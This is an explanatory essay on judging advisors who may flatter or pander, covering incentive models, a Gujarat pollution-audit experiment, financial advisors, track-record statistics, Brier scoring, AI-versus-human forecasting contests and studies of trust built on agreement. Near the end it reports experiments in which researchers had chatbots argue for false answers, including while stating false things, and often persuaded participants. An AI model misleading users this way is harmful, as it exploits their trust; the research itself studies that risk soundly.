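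The woman averages 5.75. If her job were worth only 5, she would follow every recommendation, he would have no reason to pander, and she would average 6. Her better alternative makes her worse off because it makes her harder to persuade. She would also get 6 if she let him choose the site. This works only if they agree about the sites, so she shouldn't hand the choice to a consultant who gets a commission from one of the landlords.

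This consultant can work out which recommendation will satisfy the client from public facts they both have, whereas a yes-man has to find out what she privately thinks. Keeping her opinion to herself will therefore protect her from a yes-man, but an advisor can still pander to her as long as he knows what she would need to hear to say yes.

### When the client can verify claims

All these advisors can say whatever they like. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theoretical work on communication into models that allow this freedom and models in which the client can verify what she hears, so an advisor can withhold information but can't lie. When the client can verify what she hears, an advisor with an obvious interest may end up revealing everything.

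A landlord might have the previous tenant's audited accounts, which he can withhold from a prospective tenant but can't alter. The accounts could be excellent, good, fair, poor or terrible. If they are excellent, he will show them, so a prospective tenant who is shown nothing can conclude that they aren't excellent. A landlord with good accounts will then show his too, to set himself apart from those with worse ones. The same reasoning applies to fair accounts and then to poor ones, until only a landlord with terrible accounts has nothing to gain by showing them. The prospective tenant should therefore treat a landlord's silence as bad news.

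Her skepticism forces disclosure only if she knows that the accounts exist and which decision the landlord wants. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examined the common assumption that competition among interested parties brings out all the relevant facts. They found that a sophisticated and well-informed decision maker may not need competition. For an unsophisticated and poorly informed one, competition is generally not enough, though it can help if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. Two agents who want to let the same shop will both withhold the accounts, but a landlord trying to let a different shop has good reason to tell her about them.

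The friend's opinion that the bakery will do well isn't verifiable in this sense, but his claim that he looked up the rent is. If she knows he looked it up and he says nothing about it, she can draw the same conclusion as she would about the landlord.

### Financial advisors and their clients' portfolios

Financial advice combines several of these problems. The client picks and pays the advisor, and she may not know for years, if ever, whether his advice was good. Washington Monthly's *think twice about that financial advisor* (2012) says that the right advice is often simple and free, and that the right product is often a cheap index fund, which follows the market and earns the advisor little commission.

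In *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) trained people to pose as clients and sent them to advisors in the Boston area with different investment portfolios. Some portfolios reflected a bias that suited the advisors' financial interests, such as chasing funds with high recent returns. Others ran counter to those interests, such as portfolios with a lot of the client's company stock or with index funds that charged very low fees. Because the researchers assigned the portfolios, they could compare how advisors responded to clients' views depending on whether those views benefited the advisors financially.

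The advisors failed to correct their clients' biases and often reinforced the ones that made the advisors money. They encouraged visitors who chased returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on visitors who already had a well-diversified, low-fee portfolio.

These advisors weren't plain flatterers, because they were willing to contradict a client who was doing well without them. Disagreement from a flatterer deserves full weight, but a financial advisor may gain a good deal by telling a client to get out of index funds, so that advice is as suspect as his agreement with a client who chases returns. He would be more convincing if he told the client to keep the index funds. The visits can't show whether the advisors knew their advice was bad or had come to believe in the products they sold.

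Honest advisors may find it hard to compete if many consumers know little about finance, Schoar explains in a statement that Democrats on the House Oversight Committee published. Less scrupulous advisors may lure these consumers with exaggerated claims. Clients who can't tell which advisor is right may choose the one whose answer pleases them more. Competition has the opposite effect in the model of news outlets, where a rival helps by exposing the truth.

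### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The financial study shows how advisors behave under one set of incentives. To learn whether better incentives would make them more truthful, researchers have to change the incentives and compare the results. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) did this in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

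Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their emissions. The regulator relies on the report, but the plant hires and pays the auditor. Under rules meant as safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose their license for false reports. Yet plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, often less than the measurements would have cost, and some auditors had evidently stopped taking them.

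The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions. The researchers left about half under the old system. For the other half, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid him from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

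Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know that anyone would repeat their readings. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the colleges found that 59% did. In the auditors' reports, 73% of the readings fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. An auditor who makes up a number has good reason to choose one in that range, because a narrow pass attracts less attention than a very low reading. Some of the plants were much cleaner than their auditors reported, which suggests that the auditors often hadn't measured anything.

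Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limits when it wasn't. At plants under the old system, the colleges found 44% of readings over the limit across all pollutants, and auditors passed about 29 percentage points more readings than the colleges did. If auditors never failed a clean reading, they passed about 65% of the violations, which is a rough estimate of their pleasing rate. Under the new system, that rate was about 14%. The likelihood ratio of a clean report therefore rose from about 1.5, which is weak evidence, to about 7.

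Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year, and these firms reported higher pollution at the plants where they worked under the new terms. So even if more honest people volunteered for the new scheme, that doesn't explain the result. The improvement was partial, since 39% of auditors' particulate readings under the new system still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

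The plants' average emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants cut back. Duflo and colleagues think these plants expected the regulator to get accurate reports and feared its penalties, which it tended to reserve for the worst offenders.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They have some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also give reasons to think the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, and occasional checks would do little to offset that. Without checks, an auditor paid a higher fee could still agree to a side payment from the plant. Assigning auditors to plants at random wouldn't help much if the fee didn't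 cover the cost of measuring, because an auditor with no one to please can still save money by inventing the numbers. Duflo and colleagues caution that the findings may not apply to other industries or countries.

The auditors wanted to please the plants, but the regulator needed the truth and, as a separate party, could change the terms. The woman with the bakery is both the person her advisors want to please and the person who needs the truth. She can't choose her friends at random, but she can pay an accountant the same fee whatever he concludes, and tell him beforehand that someone else will check his figures.

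## What does a track record of accuracy prove?

A flat fee removes the accountant's reason to please the woman, but he may still be a poor judge of bakeries. To find out, she needs to see how his earlier answers turned out. The analyst at the lending firm has such a record, with 45 right out of 50. His 90% score describes only those 50 answers, and she has to infer his competence from them. An advisor who is right only 80% of the time has about a one in 20 chance of getting at least 45 of 50 right.

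### From a record to an estimate

Suppose a client knows nothing about an advisor beforehand and considers every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that his next answer will be right:

(right answers + 1) / (total answers + 2)

The result is the same as if the advisor had answered two more questions and got one right. The interval in the table has a 95% probability of containing his competence. The last column shows how far his next answer should move the client's odds, assuming he is equally accurate about true and false claims.

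| Record | Expected accuracy | 95% interval | Likelihood ratio of the next answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 83% | 59% to 98% | 5 |
| 18 of 20 | 86% | 70% to 97% | 6.3 |
| 45 of 50 | 88% | 79% to 96% | 7.7 |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 78% | 2.3 |

The first three advisors all got 90% right, but a longer record justifies more trust. The advisor who got nine out of ten right could still be little better than a coin flip. Even so, if the client has to choose between him and the one who got 70 out of 100 right, she should choose him, because there is about an 88% chance that he is the more accurate of the two.

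A client often knows roughly how accurate people in an advisor's profession are. If they are usually right about 70% of the time, she can add ten imaginary earlier answers, seven of them right, to the advisor's record. A record of nine right out of ten then gives an estimate of 80% (16 out of 20), and the analyst's 45 out of 50 gives 87% (52 out of 60). Her starting assumption matters less as the record grows.

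The formula also treats every answer as a separate test. If all 50 shops opened during the same boom, one lucky guess about the economy could explain most of the analyst's successes. The forecasting platform Metaculus gives some tournament questions less weight because their outcomes may be related.

### How long does a record have to be?

Suppose the woman wants to know whether an advisor is right 90% of the time or only 70%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds in favor of 90% by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.29, and each mistake divides them by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3.

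If the advisor's true competence is *a* and the rival possibility is *b*, the average number of questions needed to reach odds of 20 to 1 is roughly

ln 20 / [*a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*))]

Telling a 90% advisor from a 70% one takes about 26 scored questions, and telling a 70% advisor from a 60% one takes about 139. Luck makes a big difference. A score of 24 right out of 26 favors 90% over 70% by 46 to 1, but 22 right favors it by only 3 to 1. The analyst's record favors 90% over 70% by more than 300 to 1, but 90% over 80% by only 6 to 1.

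Even a fairly long record may fail to distinguish a good advisor from a slightly better one. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) compared the forecasts of seven language models over 104 soccer matches. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 21 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant.

### Scoring probabilities

Counting right answers wastes information when advisors give probabilities. If a shop survives, an advisor who gave it a 51% chance and one who gave it 99% both count as right.

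The usual measure of forecasting accuracy is the Brier score. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasting, defines it for a yes-or-no question as (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an advisor gives three shops 80%, 60% and 30% chances of surviving, and only the first two survive. His scores are 0.04, 0.16 and 0.09, which average about 0.10. Someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

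An advisor who cares only about his Brier score does best to state his real belief. Suppose he thinks a shop has a 70% chance of succeeding. If he says 70%, he can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If he says 90%, he can expect a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. In general, stating a probability different from his belief adds the square of the difference to his expected score. This works because the Brier score squares the distance between forecast and outcome. If it used the plain distance, he would do best to say 100% whenever he thought an event more likely than not.

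The penalty for a little flattery is small, however. An advisor who adds 10 percentage points to every forecast to please his clients worsens his average score by only 0.01, as long as his original forecasts were accurate. His calibration shows the problem more clearly, because of the shops he gives an 80% chance of surviving, only 70% survive.

Good calibration isn't enough to make an advisor useful. If 50 of 100 shops will survive, an advisor who gives each a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated, but he can't help anyone choose between them. His Brier score is 0.25. A second advisor gives 50 of the shops a 90% chance and the rest a 10% chance. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second survive, he is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is better, at 0.09.

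An advisor who gives 60% to every shop that survives and 40% to every shop that fails is badly calibrated and scores 0.16, but he separates the two groups perfectly. Forecasters call this ability discrimination. A client who has seen his record could read his 60% as a yes and his 40% as a no, and always be right. She can correct for poor calibration this way, but she couldn't make up for a lack of discrimination.

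### What a good record looks like

Forecasting tournaments provide some of the best records of human judgment. Tetlock and a fellow psychologist, Barbara Mellers, led the Good Judgment Project, which asked volunteers to forecast world events. They called the most accurate volunteers superforecasters. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as well 300 days ahead as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

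Metaculus runs tournaments for AI forecasters, which it calls bots, and its spring 2026 contest shows how to collect a record carefully. Ten professional human forecasters answered 99 questions that the bots also faced, all about events that hadn't happened yet. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them. It also chose the ten bots for the opposing team by their scores on other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team by getting lucky on the 99.

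Metaculus compares two forecasters by taking the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened and multiplying its logarithm by 100. In the second quarter of 2025, Metaculus reported that the bot team scored −20 against the professionals, which means it typically gave the true outcome a probability about 18% lower than they did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports scores of −1.25 for spring 2026 and −0.26 for that summer. The professionals' lead wasn't statistically significant in either 2026 contest, but that doesn't prove the teams are equal, since the 95% interval for spring runs from −4.9 to 2.4.

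The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reached a similar result using a different method. Its *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put superforecasters 0.017 Brier points ahead of the best models, using a model run in October 2025. An otherwise accurate forecaster would score about that much worse by shifting every answer by 13 percentage points. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the gap had probably closed by July 2026.

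But the superforecasters' answers date from 2024, so the institute has to adjust for differences between the questions the two sides answered. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 forecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers, while superforecasters normally do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has a stake in the comparison, but the institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time and plans to collect new human forecasts.

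### How a good record can mislead

A high score may mean only that the questions were easy. In the spring Metaculus tournament, the answer to 67% of the yes-or-no questions was no, so a bot that always said no would have been right two-thirds of the time. Comparing advisors on the same questions avoids this problem.

Forecasting questions that have already been resolved can be easier than they look. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tester in 2025 who asks a model to pretend it is 2021 and predict whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the tester could already know the answer only if it was no. The paper found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one earlier dataset, and at least 10% in another, gave away their answers in similar ways. Search engines can also return pages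 updated after the supposed date of the forecast. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) claims that its system matched superforecasters on already resolved questions, but for these reasons that is weaker evidence than a live contest would be.

Advisors can also choose which answers to show. If an advisor is right 60% of the time and leaves out half his mistakes, his record will show 75%. The client should ask for every forecast he made during a given period, preferably from a list he couldn't edit afterward. People who set a test can distort it by accident. Paleka and colleagues point out that a company that shuts down gets less news coverage, so testers who write questions from old news stories will rarely ask about its later revenue.

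An honest and complete record can still mislead if the client notices the advisor only because he did well. Suppose 1,000 advisors answer ten questions by flipping coins. About 11 of them will get at least nine right. The formula would estimate the accuracy of each of those at 83% or higher, but on ten new questions they would average five right.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder whose AI turned $35 into about $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. A gambler with no skill who staked everything on each of 16 fair double-or-nothing bets would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of doing as well. If 100,000 people tried it, one or two would probably succeed, and those are the ones people would hear about. Hindustan Times identifies the winner as a developer of the forecasting system Preseen. Preseen's third place in the spring 2026 Metaculus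 Cup is more useful evidence because it comes from a different test. But Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, describes such tournament results as more like exhibitions than strict head-to-head contests.

Contests may also favor reckless forecasters. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who thinks an election is a toss-up but bases every prediction on one side winning. Half the time he will do very badly, but he has a much better chance of topping the leaderboard than a forecaster who gives honest probabilities.

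Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, looked for lucky winners among 527 ForecastBench entries by comparing them with the prediction-market prices that the benchmark shows to forecasters. Most did worse than the price. The superforecasters and a system from the firm Cassi AI did better on a simple statistical test, but luck alone would have produced about two such results. No entry beat the price after a correction for the number of tests. Dominus gives those two entries some credit because other people had already singled them out. This argument is stronger for the superforecasters, who earned their name in earlier tournaments, than for Cassi's system, which attracted attention through its rank on the same benchmark.

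An advisor who has been accurate on one kind of question may be less accurate on another. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems tested by the Forecasting Research Institute about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. It also says that top forecasters, both human and AI, have underestimated AI progress every year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions in a tournament on threats to humanity, so a strong general record gave no clear advantage over knowing the field.

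The time horizon of a track record matters too. The woman is asking about the end of her bakery's second year, but the Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* says most of the ForecastBench questions with known answers are short-term.

With a chatbot, the client also has to check which version earned the record. Metaculus gave many models the same instructions, and the bot using GPT-5.1 at its high reasoning setting averaged 11.3 points against the other models. At its standard setting, the same model averaged 4.6. The newer GPT-5.2 scored 8.6 at the high setting, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Metaculus also let outside developers update their bots during the tournament, so one bot's score may combine several versions. A firm of human analysts has the same problem when its best forecaster leaves, but a software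 company can switch every client to a new version overnight.

### When the advisor knows what the client thinks

The analyst's record should carry over to the woman fairly well, because she is a stranger to him, as were the owners of the shops he judged earlier. But suppose her friend had also got 45 out of 50 right, on shops whose owners he had never met. She could estimate his competence from that record, but not his pleasing rate, because with nobody to please, a man who flatters seven times in ten is just as likely to get 45 right as one who never flatters. Even 5,000 questions would not help her tell which he is, because the likelihood ratio between the two would still be 1.

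She can work out from such a record how much weight to give his no, which should divide her odds by about 7.7 however often he says yes just to please her. His yes could multiply her odds by anything from 1 to 7.7, depending on how often he does that.

To learn how far to trust an advisor's agreement, a client needs a record of answers he gave when he knew his clients' views and had a reason to please them. Even then, his overall accuracy can hide the flattery. Suppose he repeats the client's view 70% of the time and otherwise gives his own judgment, which is right 90% of the time. If his clients are right half the time, he will be right 62% of the time. But if they are right 90% of the time, he will also be right 90% of the time, the same as if he had always been candid.

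She should therefore score his answers separately for the questions she got right and the questions she got wrong. His accuracy is *s* + (1 − *s*)*a* in the first group and (1 − *s*)*a* in the second, so the difference is *s*, his pleasing rate. In this example, he is right 97% of the time when she is right and 27% of the time when she is wrong, so his pleasing rate is 70%.

The questions that the person seeking advice got wrong are by far the most informative. If she already knows that an advisor is right 90% of the time when he is candid, about seven such questions will on average give 20-to-1 evidence that he is always candid rather than flattering her half the time. If she is right four times in five, she will need about 28 questions in all to get that much evidence. She could cut that to about 13 by flipping a coin to decide which answer to present as her own view, as long as he believes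 her.

An advisor's truthfulness can depend a lot on conditions. The Gujarat audit firms that worked under both payment systems were more truthful when the central fund paid them than when the plant did, so a regulator who knew only their work for the fund would have trusted them too much when the plant was paying.

Dominus provides a related comparison for AI models from ForecastBench, which runs its baseline models twice on the same market questions, with and without the market price. On a scale where always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 by repeating the price. Good Judgment notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A close match doesn't prove copying, and a price isn't a client whom the model might want to please. But the models' scores depended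 heavily on the opinion they were shown, which was usually well informed. A model that relied as heavily on a mistaken client's opinion would do worse than it does alone.

A chatbot's score on an ordinary exam is like the friend's record with strangers, because the exam questions don't include a user's opinion. The score can be excellent evidence of competence, but a user who has already said what she hopes to hear needs to know how the same version of the chatbot answered other users who did the same and were wrong.

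## Can you judge an advisor without learning the right answers?

Most clients have no scored record to consult. The woman with the bakery asks her friend about suppliers, staff and prices, acts on some of what he tells her, and rarely finds out whether he was right. She does learn every time whether he agreed with her. People often judge advisors by agreement instead, and under some conditions this works.

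Suppose she is right with probability *c* on each question and her advisor reaches his view independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, give the probability of that as

*ca* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *a*)

If she is 80% sure of each answer and right about 80% of the time, an advisor who is right 90% of the time will agree with her on 74% of questions. They will both be right on 72% and both wrong on 2%. An advisor who guesses will agree with her 50% of the time, so over enough questions she can tell the two apart without learning the right answers.

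A client can judge an advisor without learning the right answers, but it takes much longer. When she learned the answers, she needed about 26 questions to tell an advisor who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 70% of the time. If she knows only how often each advisor agrees with her, she will see agreement rates of 74% and 62%, and she will need about 93 questions.

The method also depends on her already knowing something. As with the news outlets, she can't judge competence from agreement if she is right only half the time. If she is wrong more often than right, better advisors will agree with her less. Agreement is therefore least useful on the subjects where she most needs advice.

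### When an advisor agrees too often

Suppose the advisor agrees with her on ten out of ten questions. If she considers only two possibilities, that he is competent or that he is guessing, and starts out thinking them equally likely, she should now be 98% sure he is competent. A competent advisor has about a 5% chance of agreeing ten times in a row (0.74 to the tenth power), while a guesser has about a 0.1% chance.

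If he could also be a flatterer who always agrees, and all three possibilities were equally likely at the start, the same ten agreements would make it 95% likely that he is a flatterer and less than 5% likely that he is competent. Even if she had given flattery only a 5% chance beforehand, it would now be 68% likely.

The advisor is the same in both calculations. Her first was wrong because she left out the explanation that fits best. Even an advisor who was never wrong would agree with her only 80% of the time, because she is wrong the other 20%. If an advisor keeps agreeing with her more often than she is right, he isn't judging independently.

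A clever flatterer will disagree now and then. The table is based on a flatterer who echoes her nine times in ten and guesses the rest of the time. As before, the three possibilities start out equally likely.

| Agreements in ten | Competent | Guessing | Flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 43% | 56% | under 1% |
| 7 | 67% | 31% | 3% |
| 8 | 70% | 11% | 19% |
| 9 | 35% | 2% | 63% |
| 10 | 8% | under 1% | 92% |

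The best result an honest advisor can hope for is about eight out of ten. Beyond that, every further agreement counts against him.

She can learn more by noticing which questions he agrees on, since repeated agreement is more suspicious on questions she was unsure about. Suppose she is 95% sure on half of the questions and 65% sure on the rest, which still averages 80%. A competent, candid advisor will agree with her on 86% of the first group and 62% of the second, while a flatterer will agree equally often on both.

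An advisor can also agree with a client too often without trying to please him. If both read the same newspaper, they will make the same mistakes, and each will take the other's agreement as a sign of good judgment.

### Whom people trust without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung tested whether people can use agreement in this way. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and said which held more. The program adjusted the difficulty so that they were right about 71% of the time. They then heard a recorded voice give an advisor's opinion and could revise their answer. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers.

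In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisors judged independently. Two were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Participants rated the accurate advisors higher and moved further toward their answers, and the researchers found no reliable difference between people who got feedback and those who didn't. In the group without feedback alone, the advisors' accuracy clearly affected participants' answers, but its effect on their ratings fell just short of statistical significance. So people learned something about the advisors without seeing the right answers, though on a task where their own judgment was fairly good.

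The second experiment separated agreement from accuracy. One advisor was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant 80% of the time. He agreed with about 79% of the participant's right answers and 83% of the wrong ones, so his agreement was, if anything, a reason for the participant to doubt an answer. Another advisor was right 80% of the time but agreed only 60% of the time. He also agreed with about 79% of the right answers, but with only 17% of the wrong ones, so his agreement should have multiplied the odds that the participant was right by 4.7.

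Without feedback, participants gave higher ratings to advisors who agreed with them more, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. They did move their answers somewhat further toward the accurate advisors, although this effect was borderline significant. Feedback made participants value accuracy, but between two equally accurate advisors, they still trusted the one who agreed more.

Pescetelli and Yeung think people weigh each agreement by how sure they were beforehand, much as the woman might if she kept track of her 95% and 65% questions. Someone who looks mainly at her surest answers can discover that an advisor is more accurate than she is, which she could never do if she treated his rate of agreement with her as his accuracy.

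It also has a weakness, which their third experiment exposed. Three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with the participant equally often overall. When the participant was right, one advisor agreed more often if the participant was confident, as someone with the same biases might. Another agreed more often if the participant was unsure, when support is most useful. The third was neutral. Participants with feedback trusted the advisor who backed their unsure answers more than the one who backed their confident answers. Without feedback, participants rated the advisor who backed their confident answers highest. That rating was clearly above the neutral advisor's, but its lead over the other advisor's could have been due to chance.

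A client who trusts advisors for agreeing gives them a reason to agree, as readers do with the news outlets in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model. But people don't always choose the advisor who recommends what they would have done. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then showed them three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or prepare for a presentation at work. For a person who puts caring for others above achievement, one advisor recommended the party because going shows care. Another recommended it because going would strengthen the person's reputation. The third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending yourself.

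Participants were asked which advisor they would consult about a similar decision. They picked the one who matched their reasons but not their decision 40% of the time, the one who matched both 31% of the time, and the one who matched only their decision 29% of the time. Park and colleagues suggest that people may want to hear a different view argued from values they share.

That sounds healthier than the ratings in the dot experiments, but the two results are hard to compare. The dilemmas had no right answers, so nobody could learn whether an advisor was accurate. The researchers also inferred each person's preferred decision from the questionnaire instead of asking for it, so some participants may have agreed with the advisor meant to oppose them. The preference faded when participants considered the same advisors for new tasks, such as answering an apology or screening job candidates.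 When they imagined letting an advisor act for them, they turned down all three 38% of the time.

Agreeing with an advisor's reasons is no more reliable a test of the advisor's accuracy than agreeing with the conclusions. An advisor who knows what the client cares about can justify almost any recommendation in those terms.

### Judging the advisor by what he says

A client may form an opinion of an advisor from a single statement. If a stranger tells her the Earth is flat, she will think less of the stranger. If she is strictly consistent, she may also think it slightly more likely that the Earth is flat. Philosophers have tried to work out exactly how much each belief should change.

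Bovens and Hartmann, in their 2003 book *Bayesian Epistemology*, proposed a simple model, which Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, compare with a later one by Olsson. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, a source is either perfectly reliable or pays no attention to the truth and says yes with some fixed probability *q*, usually set at one half. If the client gives the claim a probability *h* and gives the source a probability *r* of being reliable, then after a yes the probability that he is reliable becomes

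*hr* / [*hr* + (1 − *r*)*q*]

Suppose she is 80% sure that the bakery will cover its costs and 50% sure that an advisor is reliable. If he says yes, her trust in him should rise to 62% and her belief in the bakery to 92%. If he says no, her trust should fall to 29% and her belief to 57%. Both change because she judges his answer by what she already believes while also using it to revise that belief.

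The choice of *q* matters a great deal when the advisor may want to please her. If the unreliable advisor is a flatterer, he always says yes to her view, so *q* is 1. A yes should then lower her trust from 50% to 44%, even though she had expected him to be right. A no should raise it to 100%, because in this model only a reliable advisor would ever say no.

In Olsson's 2011 model, the client considers every possible accuracy for the source, from always right through guessing to always wrong, and updates the probability of each one after every report. But the model doesn't include the possibility that the source is a flatterer. The client might start by expecting him to be right about two-thirds of the time. If he then agrees with her on ten separate questions on which she is 80% sure, the same ten agreements that made flattery 95% likely will raise her estimate of his accuracy to 90%.

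People do seem to reason in roughly this way. *The Bi-directional Relationship Between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people revised their opinion of a source by how expected its claim was, and weighed its claims by how reliable they thought the source was.

The case for the method is that it would be foolish to judge an advisor without considering what he says. Someone who says the Earth is flat is more likely to be wrong about other things. The client, like Goldman's juror, often has little other evidence.

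The case against it is that the client may be judging the advisor by her own false beliefs. To illustrate with numbers added here, suppose she is 95% sure of something false, starts with the same two-thirds estimate of the advisor's accuracy in Olsson's model, and hears a well-informed advisor contradict her four times. After the first contradiction, her belief falls to 90% and her estimate of his accuracy to 52%. The second hardly changes her belief but lowers her estimate of him to 43%. She now thinks he is wrong more often than he is right, so she counts his third contradiction as evidence for her belief, which rises to 92%. After the fourth, she is back at 95% and trusts him less than when she started.

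Part of the fault is that Olsson's model treats each report as independent, even when they all come from the same source. This shortcut keeps the calculation manageable in simulations of large groups. If she weighed the four contradictions together, allowing throughout for the chance that he was right from the start, her belief would fall to 79%. But she would have to remember every report and reconsider them all whenever a new one arrives. A person who remembers only their current opinions of the claim and the advisor is closer to Olsson's model.

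Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, measured the damage in simulations. Groups of 30, 60 or 90 simulated people received reports about a single claim, some from the world and some from one another. In some groups, people adjusted their trust in a source according to how well its reports fitted what they already believed. In others, they assumed throughout that every source was right 66% of the time.

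Adjusting trust made surprisingly little difference to average accuracy. The same three researchers found much the same in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (2018), where a simulated person hears from a single source. But in the groups that adjusted their trust, some runs ended with one member more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure that it was false. When members never talked to each other, this happened only in the groups that adjusted their trust, not in those with fixed trust. Conversation made it more common in both kinds of group.

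Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves the bootstrapping problem. A client can't establish that her source is reliable by checking him against her own belief, and then establish that her belief is true by appealing to him. Checking a source this way still works if her starting belief is well founded, as it is about the shape of the Earth, but it is dangerous when she is confident and wrong.

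### Chatbots that were always wrong

In the simulations, a client heard only yes or no from an advisor. A real advisor also gives arguments, and a careful listener might spot a bad advisor by their flaws. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with chatbots.

Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. The questions were tricky enough that participants in the first two experiments got only about half of them right. Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The researchers told the advisor which answer to argue for and let it say false things. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right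 answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched.

The first three experiments used students at one American university and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since retired. The fourth used adults recruited online, and the advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant. The table shows how often people switched to the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. Confidence runs from 0% for a pure guess to 100%.

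| Experiment | Told the right answers? | Average confidence before the fifth conversation | Advisor always right before | Half right | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | No | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4, chatbot | Yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4, human | Yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | not tested |

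Participants who learned the right answer after each conversation relied less on a chatbot that had misled them. Without that feedback, the chatbot's history made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, the never-right chatbot even did slightly better than the always-right one, 48% against 38%, but that gap could easily be chance. That experiment randomly assigned students to feedback or no feedback, so the contrast between the two conditions doesn't come from comparing different groups of students at different times.

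The third experiment was also the hardest test for the chatbot, because the fifth question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the chatbot always argued for a false answer. When students got no feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong on all four earlier questions still talked nearly half of them out of their correct answer.

Feedback helped less than it should have in the first experiment. After seeing the chatbot fail four times in a row, 61% of students still adopted its answer to the fifth question. They were very unsure about that question, but the researchers estimate that people that unsure would switch about 40% of the time by chance, and 61% is significantly higher. Under the formula for an advisor with an unknown record, an advisor that has been wrong four times out of four has a one in six chance of being right the next time. The question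 had only two possible answers, so a student who took the record at face value would have picked the one the chatbot didn't recommend.

People trusted the chatbot before it had built a record. In the first conversation of the fourth experiment, it persuaded 83% of the people it disagreed with. A good record raised that figure little, if at all, while a mixed record lowered it. Human advisors started at 50%, and a good record had no detectable effect on that figure. Jones and colleagues suggest that people who had to defend an assigned answer may have explained it badly even when it was correct. When arguing for a true answer, human advisors said something false in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5.

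### Why the students didn't learn

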